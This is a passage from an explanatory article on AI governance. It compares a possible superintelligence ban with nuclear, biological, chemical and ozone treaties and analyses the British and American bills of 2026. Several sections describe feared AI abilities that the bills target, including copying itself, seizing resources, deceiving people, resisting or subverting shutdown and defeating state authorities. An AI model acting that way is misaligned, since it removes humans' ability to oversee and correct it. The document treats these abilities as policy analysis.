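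Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. Clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which small drug companies may be unable to afford. This matters less at the frontier of AI, where development already costs hundreds of millions or billions. A $50 million review would add 5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but could double the cost of a $50 million one. The effect on competition therefore depends heavily on which models need a licence.

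In the United States, a new agency would also have to defend its authority in court. Judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. The AI Now Institute advises Congress to state explicitly which questions an AI agency may decide, so that companies cannot easily challenge its authority whenever the technology changes.

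Supporters of licensing accept that governments have preparatory work to do first. *Certified Safe* lists steps they should take before requiring approval for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock in bad rules or slow safety research, and they want governments to invest first in standards, testing methods and expert staff. Nuclear regulators started licensing reactors before their methods were mature, but they had a worst case to design for and could require a thick containment building around each reactor. An AI agency that opened before it had good tests would have to choose between refusing most applications and approving models on weak evidence.

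## What do bans on weapons and dangerous research suggest for AI?

Licensing allows a technology to be used under supervision. People who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence often look to stricter precedents, such as the controls on nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and punish people who try to get around the ban with up to 20 years in prison. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls this "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Some nuclear penalties are heavier, since anyone who makes an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* says the bill would make superintelligence "as legally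 taboo as enriched uranium". That comparison is misleading because governments don't ban enriched uranium, which fuels most of the world's nuclear power stations. They restrict who can have it and keep count of it.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel as saying that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

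Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, prefers a comparison with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other microbe in ways that may make it more infectious or deadly. In *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of a November 2025 debate, he says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is "digital gain of function research". He asks why the United States regulates the biological kind but has no binding rules for the digital kind.

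All these comparisons concern how much harm AI could do. They don't show that a ban would work, and earlier bans have had very mixed results.

### Counting plutonium and uranium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed countries and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members can still run reactors and enrich uranium, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of the material goes into bombs. These checks are called safeguards.

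Safeguards depend on a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA defines it as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a country to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to visit more often where the time is shorter.

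*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, presents the significant quantity as a model for AI law. It argues that a ban on "AI that could cause extinction" would be useless, because a court could apply it only after the extinction, and that the law should instead forbid measurable steps towards that outcome, as nuclear rules do. The argument is sound, but the significant quantity sets how small a diversion inspectors should be able to detect, not how much material a country may own. Japan had more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory at the end of 2024, over 1,000 significant quantities, and broke no rule. The significant quantity is therefore closer to a compute threshold that triggers supervision than to a cap on compute.

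Experts also disagree about how large a "significant quantity" should be. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often and its member states would have to pay for it, so the choice of threshold depends partly on budgets, even though the threshold is based on physics. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* refers to an earlier proposal to divide the values by about eight, which would mean 1 kg of plutonium.

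In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 checks across 190 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries was in peaceful use, but for another 92 it could vouch only for the material they had declared. The difference matters because Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but signing it is voluntary.

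Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose access. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate of the country's most sensitive stockpile, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. This uranium was up to 60% uranium-235:

440.9 kg × 60% ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had measured the stockpile to a tenth of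 a kilogram, but a year and a half later nobody outside Iran can verify where it is.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine is still far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The treaty helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, which made it easier for them to go without their own weapons.

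### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research for such weapons and provided for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

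The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme ever.

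One motive for the Soviet biological weapons program was to catch up in biology, where the country had fallen behind. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that scientists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. A weapons ban can therefore fail partly because researchers want the money and equipment that come with the forbidden work.

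Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but they had no right to inspect the site. The full extent of the programme emerged only after two defections, according to Chas (2022). The first was in 1989, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly told American and British leaders in 1990 and 1991 that the programme did not exist. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

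The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member countries but no inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their laboratories.

### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers

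The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Countries must declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision. The treaty also lists dangerous chemicals and sets stricter controls on the more dangerous ones. Each country may hold at most one tonne of chemicals from the most dangerous group, and only for research, medicine and protection. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

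The treaty has done less to stop small or improvised attacks. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, so chlorine, which is legal for cleaning water, is banned in a bomb. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy in England. In July 2026, Britain was still imposing sanctions on Russian scientists over that attack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Inspectors who can supervise the destruction of thousands of tonnes of declared chemicals will still struggle to find a few grams that a government wants to hide.

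A 1995 protocol forbids countries to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but it has no inspectors. Countries can still develop these weapons, and lasers that measure distances or guide bombs remain legal even if they blind someone by accident. At about the time of the agreement, the United States cancelled one programme that had raised concerns, and no army has used blinding lasers on a large scale since. But armies did not depend on these weapons and had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

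### Cloning, edited embryos and risky virus research

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning. Britain's law carries up to ten years in prison. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has produced a verified human clone. The technique was very unreliable, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few people wanted to clone humans.

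Limits on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children can pass on, have been less successful. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. Chinese rules already forbade this, but they were weak, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made starting such a pregnancy a specific crime. The ban didn't prevent these births, but scientists around the world condemned He's work, and no clinic has openly offered the procedure. That could change if editing becomes safe enough for parents to want it.

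The American pause on gain-of-function research was narrower than Tegmark's comparison might suggest. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review risky projects individually before funding them. President Trump ordered another pause on federal funding in May 2025.

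This was a moratorium that led to case-by-case approval. The government could impose the moratorium quickly because it was paying for the work. Companies develop frontier AI mostly with private money, so a comparable pause on AI would need a law that applied to everyone.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements, and it restricted products that people used every day. Refrigerators, spray cans and foams contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. The agreement first required wealthy countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs, and later amendments changed this to a full phase-out. It defines a country's consumption as:

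consumption = production + imports − exports

It also weights each chemical by the damage it does, so a tonne of one common fire-extinguishing gas counts as ten tonnes of the main CFC.

Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Companies such as DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes. Poorer countries received extra time and funding to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Essential uses such as asthma inhalers were exempt. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

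### Four conditions for a lasting ban

These cases suggest four conditions that help a ban last: the banned activity depends on an input that someone can count, a clear line separates banned from lawful uses, the people and governments bound by the ban have little to gain from the banned activity (which the table calls low private value), and inspectors can check compliance.

| | Countable input | Clear line | Low private value | Inspection | Result |
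|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | No, for some governments | Yes | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
| Biological weapons | No | No | For most governments | No | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, in bulk | Partly | For most governments | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some attacks since |
| Blinding lasers | No | Mostly | Yes | No | No large-scale use |
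| Cloning and germline editing | No | Yes | So far | Partly | No verified clones, three edited children |
| Gain-of-function funding | Partly | No | Partly | Through funders | Three-year pause, then case-by-case review |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes | Once substitutes existed | Yes | About 99% phased out |

A ban can work without all four conditions. The ban on blinding laser weapons has held without inspectors or anything to count, because armies had little use for the weapons. The other conditions matter more when the banned thing is valuable, since more people will try to get around the rules.

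### How AI scores

AI partly meets the condition of having an input that can be counted. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects that governments can track. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, points out that a model consists of "bits", which are very hard to regulate. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, whereas physics limits how far the plutonium needed for a bomb can fall. The lawyer's essay warns that if a law limited compute, companies would design dangerous systems that stayed under the limit. It suggests basing the law on demonstrated abilities instead, such as whether a system can copy itself or seize resources. These abilities are closer to the actual danger, but they are not a physical quantity that inspectors can measure, as uranium is.

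In biology, Ball prefers to control physical bottlenecks, such as high-security laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order. Such controls are a good way to stop someone who uses AI to design a virus, because that person still has to make it. They would do much less against an AI system that caused harm through computers alone.

A clear line is harder to draw for AI. Ball imagines a system that has largely solved mathematics, greatly speeds up science and writes better software than any person, without threatening anyone. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would cover this system under most legal definitions. He expects that in practice a ban would allow the next model and forbid the one after. He also argues that researchers have to build at least large parts of such a system to learn whether it is safe. A ban would then need an exception for approved researchers, which would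 give them a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets five countries keep the nuclear weapons it denies to everyone else.

Tegmark replies that the law would not have to define superintelligence. Instead, developers would have to show independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, including that they could keep it under control, and regulators would reject any system that failed. This avoids much of the definition problem, although someone would still have to decide which systems needed a licence. As Ball notes in the debate, this is a licensing regime rather than simply a ban.

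The sharpest disagreement is over whether superintelligence would benefit the state that built it. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, but a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Sobel likewise argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that such a system would not be a weapon a country could "possess and wield", and would endanger its makers as much as anyone else. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence should be easier to agree on than a ban on nuclear weapons, which do protect the countries that own them.

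But this works only if governments and companies believe it. A developer that expects to control its system will see an enormous prize, and can profit greatly from every model just short of the forbidden one. Tegmark thinks society could get most of the benefits from controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These tools would be substitutes, as new refrigerants were for CFCs. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the new refrigerants did the same job as the old ones, while specialised tools can't do everything a general system could. AI therefore fails this condition for now, and would meet it only if the dangers became much more widely accepted or the substitutes much better.

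AI could partly meet the last condition, inspection. Large data centres are hard to hide, but no treaty currently gives foreign inspectors access to them. Nuclear inspectors have days or months of warning because a country must process nuclear material before using it in a bomb. Some data centres, however, could switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model with little or no physical change, so occasional visits would not be enough. A trained model is also far easier to move than a stockpile of uranium. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) mentions that nuclear experts had already cautioned against copying the IAEA for AI because the technologies are so different. Llerena still favours an international regime based on risk tiers.

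### The bans that governments never agreed to

Governments find it easiest to ban things that few of them want, so the success of these treaties may be weak evidence about whether a ban would work for a technology that many people want.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose governments consider banning 20 technologies, ten that hardly anyone wants and ten that are highly valued. They ban nine of the unwanted technologies and two of the valued ones. All nine bans on unwanted technologies last, but one of the two bans on valued technologies collapses. Someone who studied only the bans would find that 10 out of 11 (91%) had lasted, even though only one of the ten valued technologies has a lasting ban.

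In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when dropping them offered little advantage. By 1907 aircraft looked more useful, and several major powers refused to sign a renewal. Another 1899 declaration banned shells designed to spread poison gas, and both sides used them in the First World War. A treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

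The Biological Weapons Convention provides a rough test, because it applied the same rules to two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for germ weapons because the country already had nuclear ones. The Soviet leadership valued them more and broke the treaty on a vast scale.

The successful bans are still useful evidence despite the selection problem, because some covered technologies that had been valuable. Companies relied on CFCs, and the United States and the Soviet Union built huge chemical arsenals before they agreed to destroy them. But the value of both had fallen by the time they were given up, because companies had substitutes for CFCs and the superpowers no longer thought they needed chemical weapons. The value of frontier AI is still rising, which gives supporters of a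 ban a reason to hurry. Blinding lasers were easier to give up because armies had not yet built their plans around them. It may already be late to do the same with AI, because the companies closest to superintelligence have invested heavily in building it.

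## What would the proposed bans on superintelligence forbid?

The British and American bills of September 2026 to ban superintelligence would also forbid some of the abilities and research that might lead to it. These further limits would affect today's developers far more than the ban itself would.

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the drafting of the British bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel presented it to the House of Commons on 8 September. A summary from the day before, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), lists the same three aims as the draft: to prohibit superintelligence, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to seek an international agreement. An MP can present a bill with little more than its title and publish the full text later, so the draft's detailed wording may not be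 final.

### A system that could defeat the state

The full draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do, not by how intelligent it is. The system must be able to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

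The British definition avoids part of Dean Ball's objection that a ban would cover a harmless system that excelled at mathematics and software. Such a system would be legal if it couldn't defeat the authorities. But a system that good at software could probably break into the government's computers, so it might be banned anyway, because the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its developers intend.

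The draft is unclear about how many of the four authorities a system must be able to defeat. It joins them with "and", so a defendant could argue that the system must be able to defeat all four. A prosecutor could reply that one is enough, in which case a model that could shut down the power grid and evade the police might already qualify, even if it could do nothing against the army.

Proving the case would also be hard, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overcome the armed forces. A court would have to rely on narrower tests and expert opinion. The draft partly deals with this by making it a crime to risk building such a system, whether or not one is built.

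### Intent, recklessness and excuses

Section 7 makes it an offence to engage, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Section 9 forbids anyone to deploy or operate a superintelligent system. These prohibitions bind the Crown, so they apply to the government as well as to private companies.

Under the draft, developers charged with the intentional offence can't defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce benefits, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of other research. A company that built a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and followed its own safety policy throughout, would still be guilty. This is the clearest example in either bill of a limit that applies whatever the developer thinks of the risk.

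To establish recklessness, the prosecution must prove that there was a substantial risk, and that the developer either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Under the draft, a court must presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a "precursor skill", an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would overcome this presumption. Breaking the government's safety rules on precursor skills would also be enough to show recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

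When deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence. Measures to keep a superintelligent system under control would not count, even if the developer spent heavily on them.

### Precursor skills and automated research

The draft lists four precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems without authorisation
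- persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm
- obtaining or controlling enough money, credit or income to acquire infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or acquiring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently, with people playing a nominal role or just following its instructions. A program that helps an expert hacker but needs guidance at every important step would not count.

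These are plausible warning signs, since a system would probably need several of them to defeat a state. But section 7 treats deliberate work to improve any one of them as facilitating superintelligence. Security companies train AI agents to attack their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. An agent that can do this can usually also break into networks without permission, so materially improving one could be a crime. A company that taught an agent to run an online shop alone might be improving the financial skill. Neither company could use its good intentions as a defense, and the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment.

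The draft has a separate category, "precursor accelerant", for research that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The only precursor accelerant it names is automated AI research, which includes AI systems choosing research questions, designing and training other models, producing training data, running whole projects and designing AI chips.

The ban on automated research applies only where an AI system has "material autonomy", meaning that it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. A researcher can therefore let an AI system propose an experiment, as long as someone approves it before the system continues. The rule would be fairly easy to understand, but also fairly easy to satisfy without real oversight, because an employee could approve hundreds of proposals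 a day without reading them properly.

The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but these clauses would have no effect until the home secretary specified the precursor skills and accelerants in regulations. The home secretary "must" do this for the four skills and for automated research, but the draft sets no deadline. A government that disliked the law could therefore delay its most immediately important parts without repealing anything.

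### The risk-based part of the British ban

Section 13 deals with developers who might improve a precursor skill by accident. The home secretary must prescribe precautions, such as removing dangerous material from training data and making sure training doesn't reward the skill. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over to the precursor skill. This could affect ordinary coding models, because people use many of the same techniques to fix software and to attack it.

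The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk that its work will materially improve a precursor skill. A small company that adapted a model to translate recipes would have little to do, while a company training a frontier model might have to run extensive checks. This is risk-based regulation inside a ban, but the duties grow with the chance of a new ability, rather than with the likelihood and severity of harm as in the EU AI Act and the US state laws. This approach needs less guesswork because an increase in hacking ability is easier to measure than the probability that the ability will lead to a catastrophe.

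The home secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers the precautions addressed, why they were adequate, and why they were no stricter than necessary. A review would follow at least every six months. That is fast for legislation, although leading developers can release several models in that time.

The home secretary could also issue an emergency direction if a precursor skill reached or approached a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction would order the developer to stop or change what it was doing, even if it had obeyed every rule. It could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but the British power would also cover systems still in development.

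Companies that supply computing power would have duties too. The home secretary could put the largest providers on a public register. Those on the register would have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one receives and, as far as they know, what it is for. Every provider, registered or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its compute to break the law. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar rule on checking customers' identities.

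### Life imprisonment and the destruction of models

An individual who broke the British ban could go to prison for life. A company could receive a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, 10% is £2 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover:

£20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ £2.7 million a day

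Conducting automated AI research would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence. That is severe for work that might never produce a dangerous system, but a court would have to consider each offender's role, seniority and efforts to reduce the risk.

Junior employees could also be liable, because the draft covers anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence. To defend themselves, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took every reasonable step to avoid it. An engineer who knew the project's purpose could not meet the second condition, even if a manager had said the work was legal.

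After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the models, data, code and equipment involved in the crime, then order the destruction of everything investigators didn't need. Deleting every copy of a dangerous model makes sense, but destroying the computers makes less sense, because they could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds and someone else could use them safely. The draft also makes no exception for equipment that belongs to an innocent cloud provider.

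Some of the draft's cross-references are wrong. Section 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but section 14 has no numbered subsections. Section 20 sets a fine for breaking section 13(7), which requires the home secretary to review the precautions. The draft also gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", although the main offences are in other parts of the bill. Lawyers could easily correct these mistakes, but defendants would exploit them if Parliament passed the draft unchanged.

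### The two American definitions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would make it illegal to develop or deploy any AI system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, the first covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

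The word "match" could make the summary's definition cover models that have already been released. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, Astra might have met the definition when it was released.

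Reports on the full bill, which followed on 23 September, describe a higher standard. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) likewise refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A system that only equalled people would not meet this definition. Which systems did meet it would still depend on whether a court compared them with an average person or with the leading experts in each field, since many models would outperform the average person long before they outperformed the experts.

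Both definitions that compare AI with human ability would cover Ball's harmless mathematician. The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to the British one and just as difficult to test.

### A ban, a pause and a licence

The American bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of the term as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. Deployment would include use inside the company that built the system.

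Two of the characteristics are the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors' earlier summary lists as a dangerous capability.

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and its precursors. It would also pause all work on advanced AI, which according to Stan means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that threshold would be illegal during the pause, whereas the EU, which uses the same number, lets developers cross it if they meet extra duties.

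The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department, and hiring enough experts might take years even with funding. A fixed end date would protect developers from these delays, but it could let training restart before anyone was ready to supervise it.

The bill combines a permanent ban, a moratorium and a licensing system. After the moratorium, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

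The bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means a court dissolves the company. As in Britain, the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

### Would the American bill outlaw today's models?

Schlangen argues that the bill would make existing AI illegal, based on what its sponsors said in the press release announcing it. They said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are both on the bill's list of forbidden characteristics. He accepts that people could disagree about when AI "greatly" accelerates research, even with recent estimates of its effect at Anthropic, but the bill's ban on automating research has no such qualifier.

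The ban on deceiving humans may be broader still, because any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive people. A court that read the clause literally could apply it to almost every general-purpose model, including small ones that the pause would not affect.

Casar told reporters that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which has a compute threshold, but it doesn't answer the objection about precursor characteristics. The sponsors' summary offers a better defence. It gives the new department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to alter existing models, not simply delete them. Stan also reports that the section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds milder than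 a ban. But a company would have to possess a forbidden model to alter it, and possession would already be illegal. The sponsors could fix this by giving companies time to comply, or by setting a minimum level for each ability.

Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less convincing, because governments already license reactors and medicines based on the harm they could do. His complaint about vagueness is stronger, because almost any useful improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill also mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, although Casar now describes stopping it as a priority.

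### A coding agent under both bills

Suppose an AI company in London trains a coding agent to speed up its research. In one version, a researcher chooses each experiment and approves the agent's plan before each stage. The agent writes the code, and a week's work takes a day. In the other, the researcher asks the agent to make the next model train 10% faster and goes home. Overnight, the agent generates 40 changes, tests them and adopts the best three.

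| | Researcher approves each stage | Agent chooses its own experiments |
|---|---|---|
| British ban on automated AI research | No breach | Breach |
| British offence of intentionally facilitating superintelligence | No breach, unless the company set out to improve a precursor skill | Breach, because automated research counts as facilitation |
| British offence of recklessness | Possible, if the agent also becomes better at hacking | Possible, for the same reason |
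| American ban on precursor characteristics | Breach, if the agent could automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Breach |
| American pause | Breach, if the company continues to develop a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Breach, on the same condition |

The table assumes that ministers have made the necessary British regulations, and that the American bill applies to the company. The main difference is that the British draft restricts how people do research, while the American bill restricts what a system can do. In Britain the company could keep the agent and use it lawfully by having a person approve each stage. Under the American bill, the company would be breaking the law if the agent had the forbidden capacity, even if a person approved each stage and the company used the agent only to build shopping websites.

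The British draft defines automated AI research as the "objective" of enabling AI systems to do such work with material autonomy. A company that plans to automate more of its research later could therefore commit the offence by working towards an agent that runs experiments overnight, before the agent could run one by itself.

Moving work abroad might not exempt the company from the British offences, which apply if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. The company could be guilty if the agent ran on computers in Texas but engineers in London designed it and managed its research. The British law would not apply if all the work took place in the United States.

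The British approach would disrupt coding agents less because it leaves a useful product on the market. The American approach offers more protection if someone steals the agent or removes the human approvals, because the agent would lack the dangerous capacity. But it would also make the agent much less useful for ordinary programming, which relies on the same capacity.

### The prospects of the two bills

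According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the British government won't support Sobel's bill, though it is "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law, even though Sobel belongs to the governing party. MPs often propose such bills mainly to draw attention to an issue, and Sobel writes that his "will compel the government to reckon with the threats". He has joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. They could support binding rules without supporting this ban, so the number doesn't show how many would vote for it.

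Fortune reports that the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled US Congress, which has struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. President Trump said the day before the bill came out that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme" to control AI. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

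Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome if AI keeps developing as it is now. But some people who share these worries don't support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar said others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

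Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. A narrower bill would avoid the argument over deception and could leave out the new department, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement. When asked how a ban would work, Casar referred to the earlier bill, which does not define the term.

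## What lies between a ban and graded duties?

Several bills in the US Congress would let the government stop a particular model without banning a whole class of AI. They differ mainly in who has to act. Under some, a developer can't release a model until someone approves it, while others allow the release unless officials make a case against the model, which is harder when the evidence is unclear.

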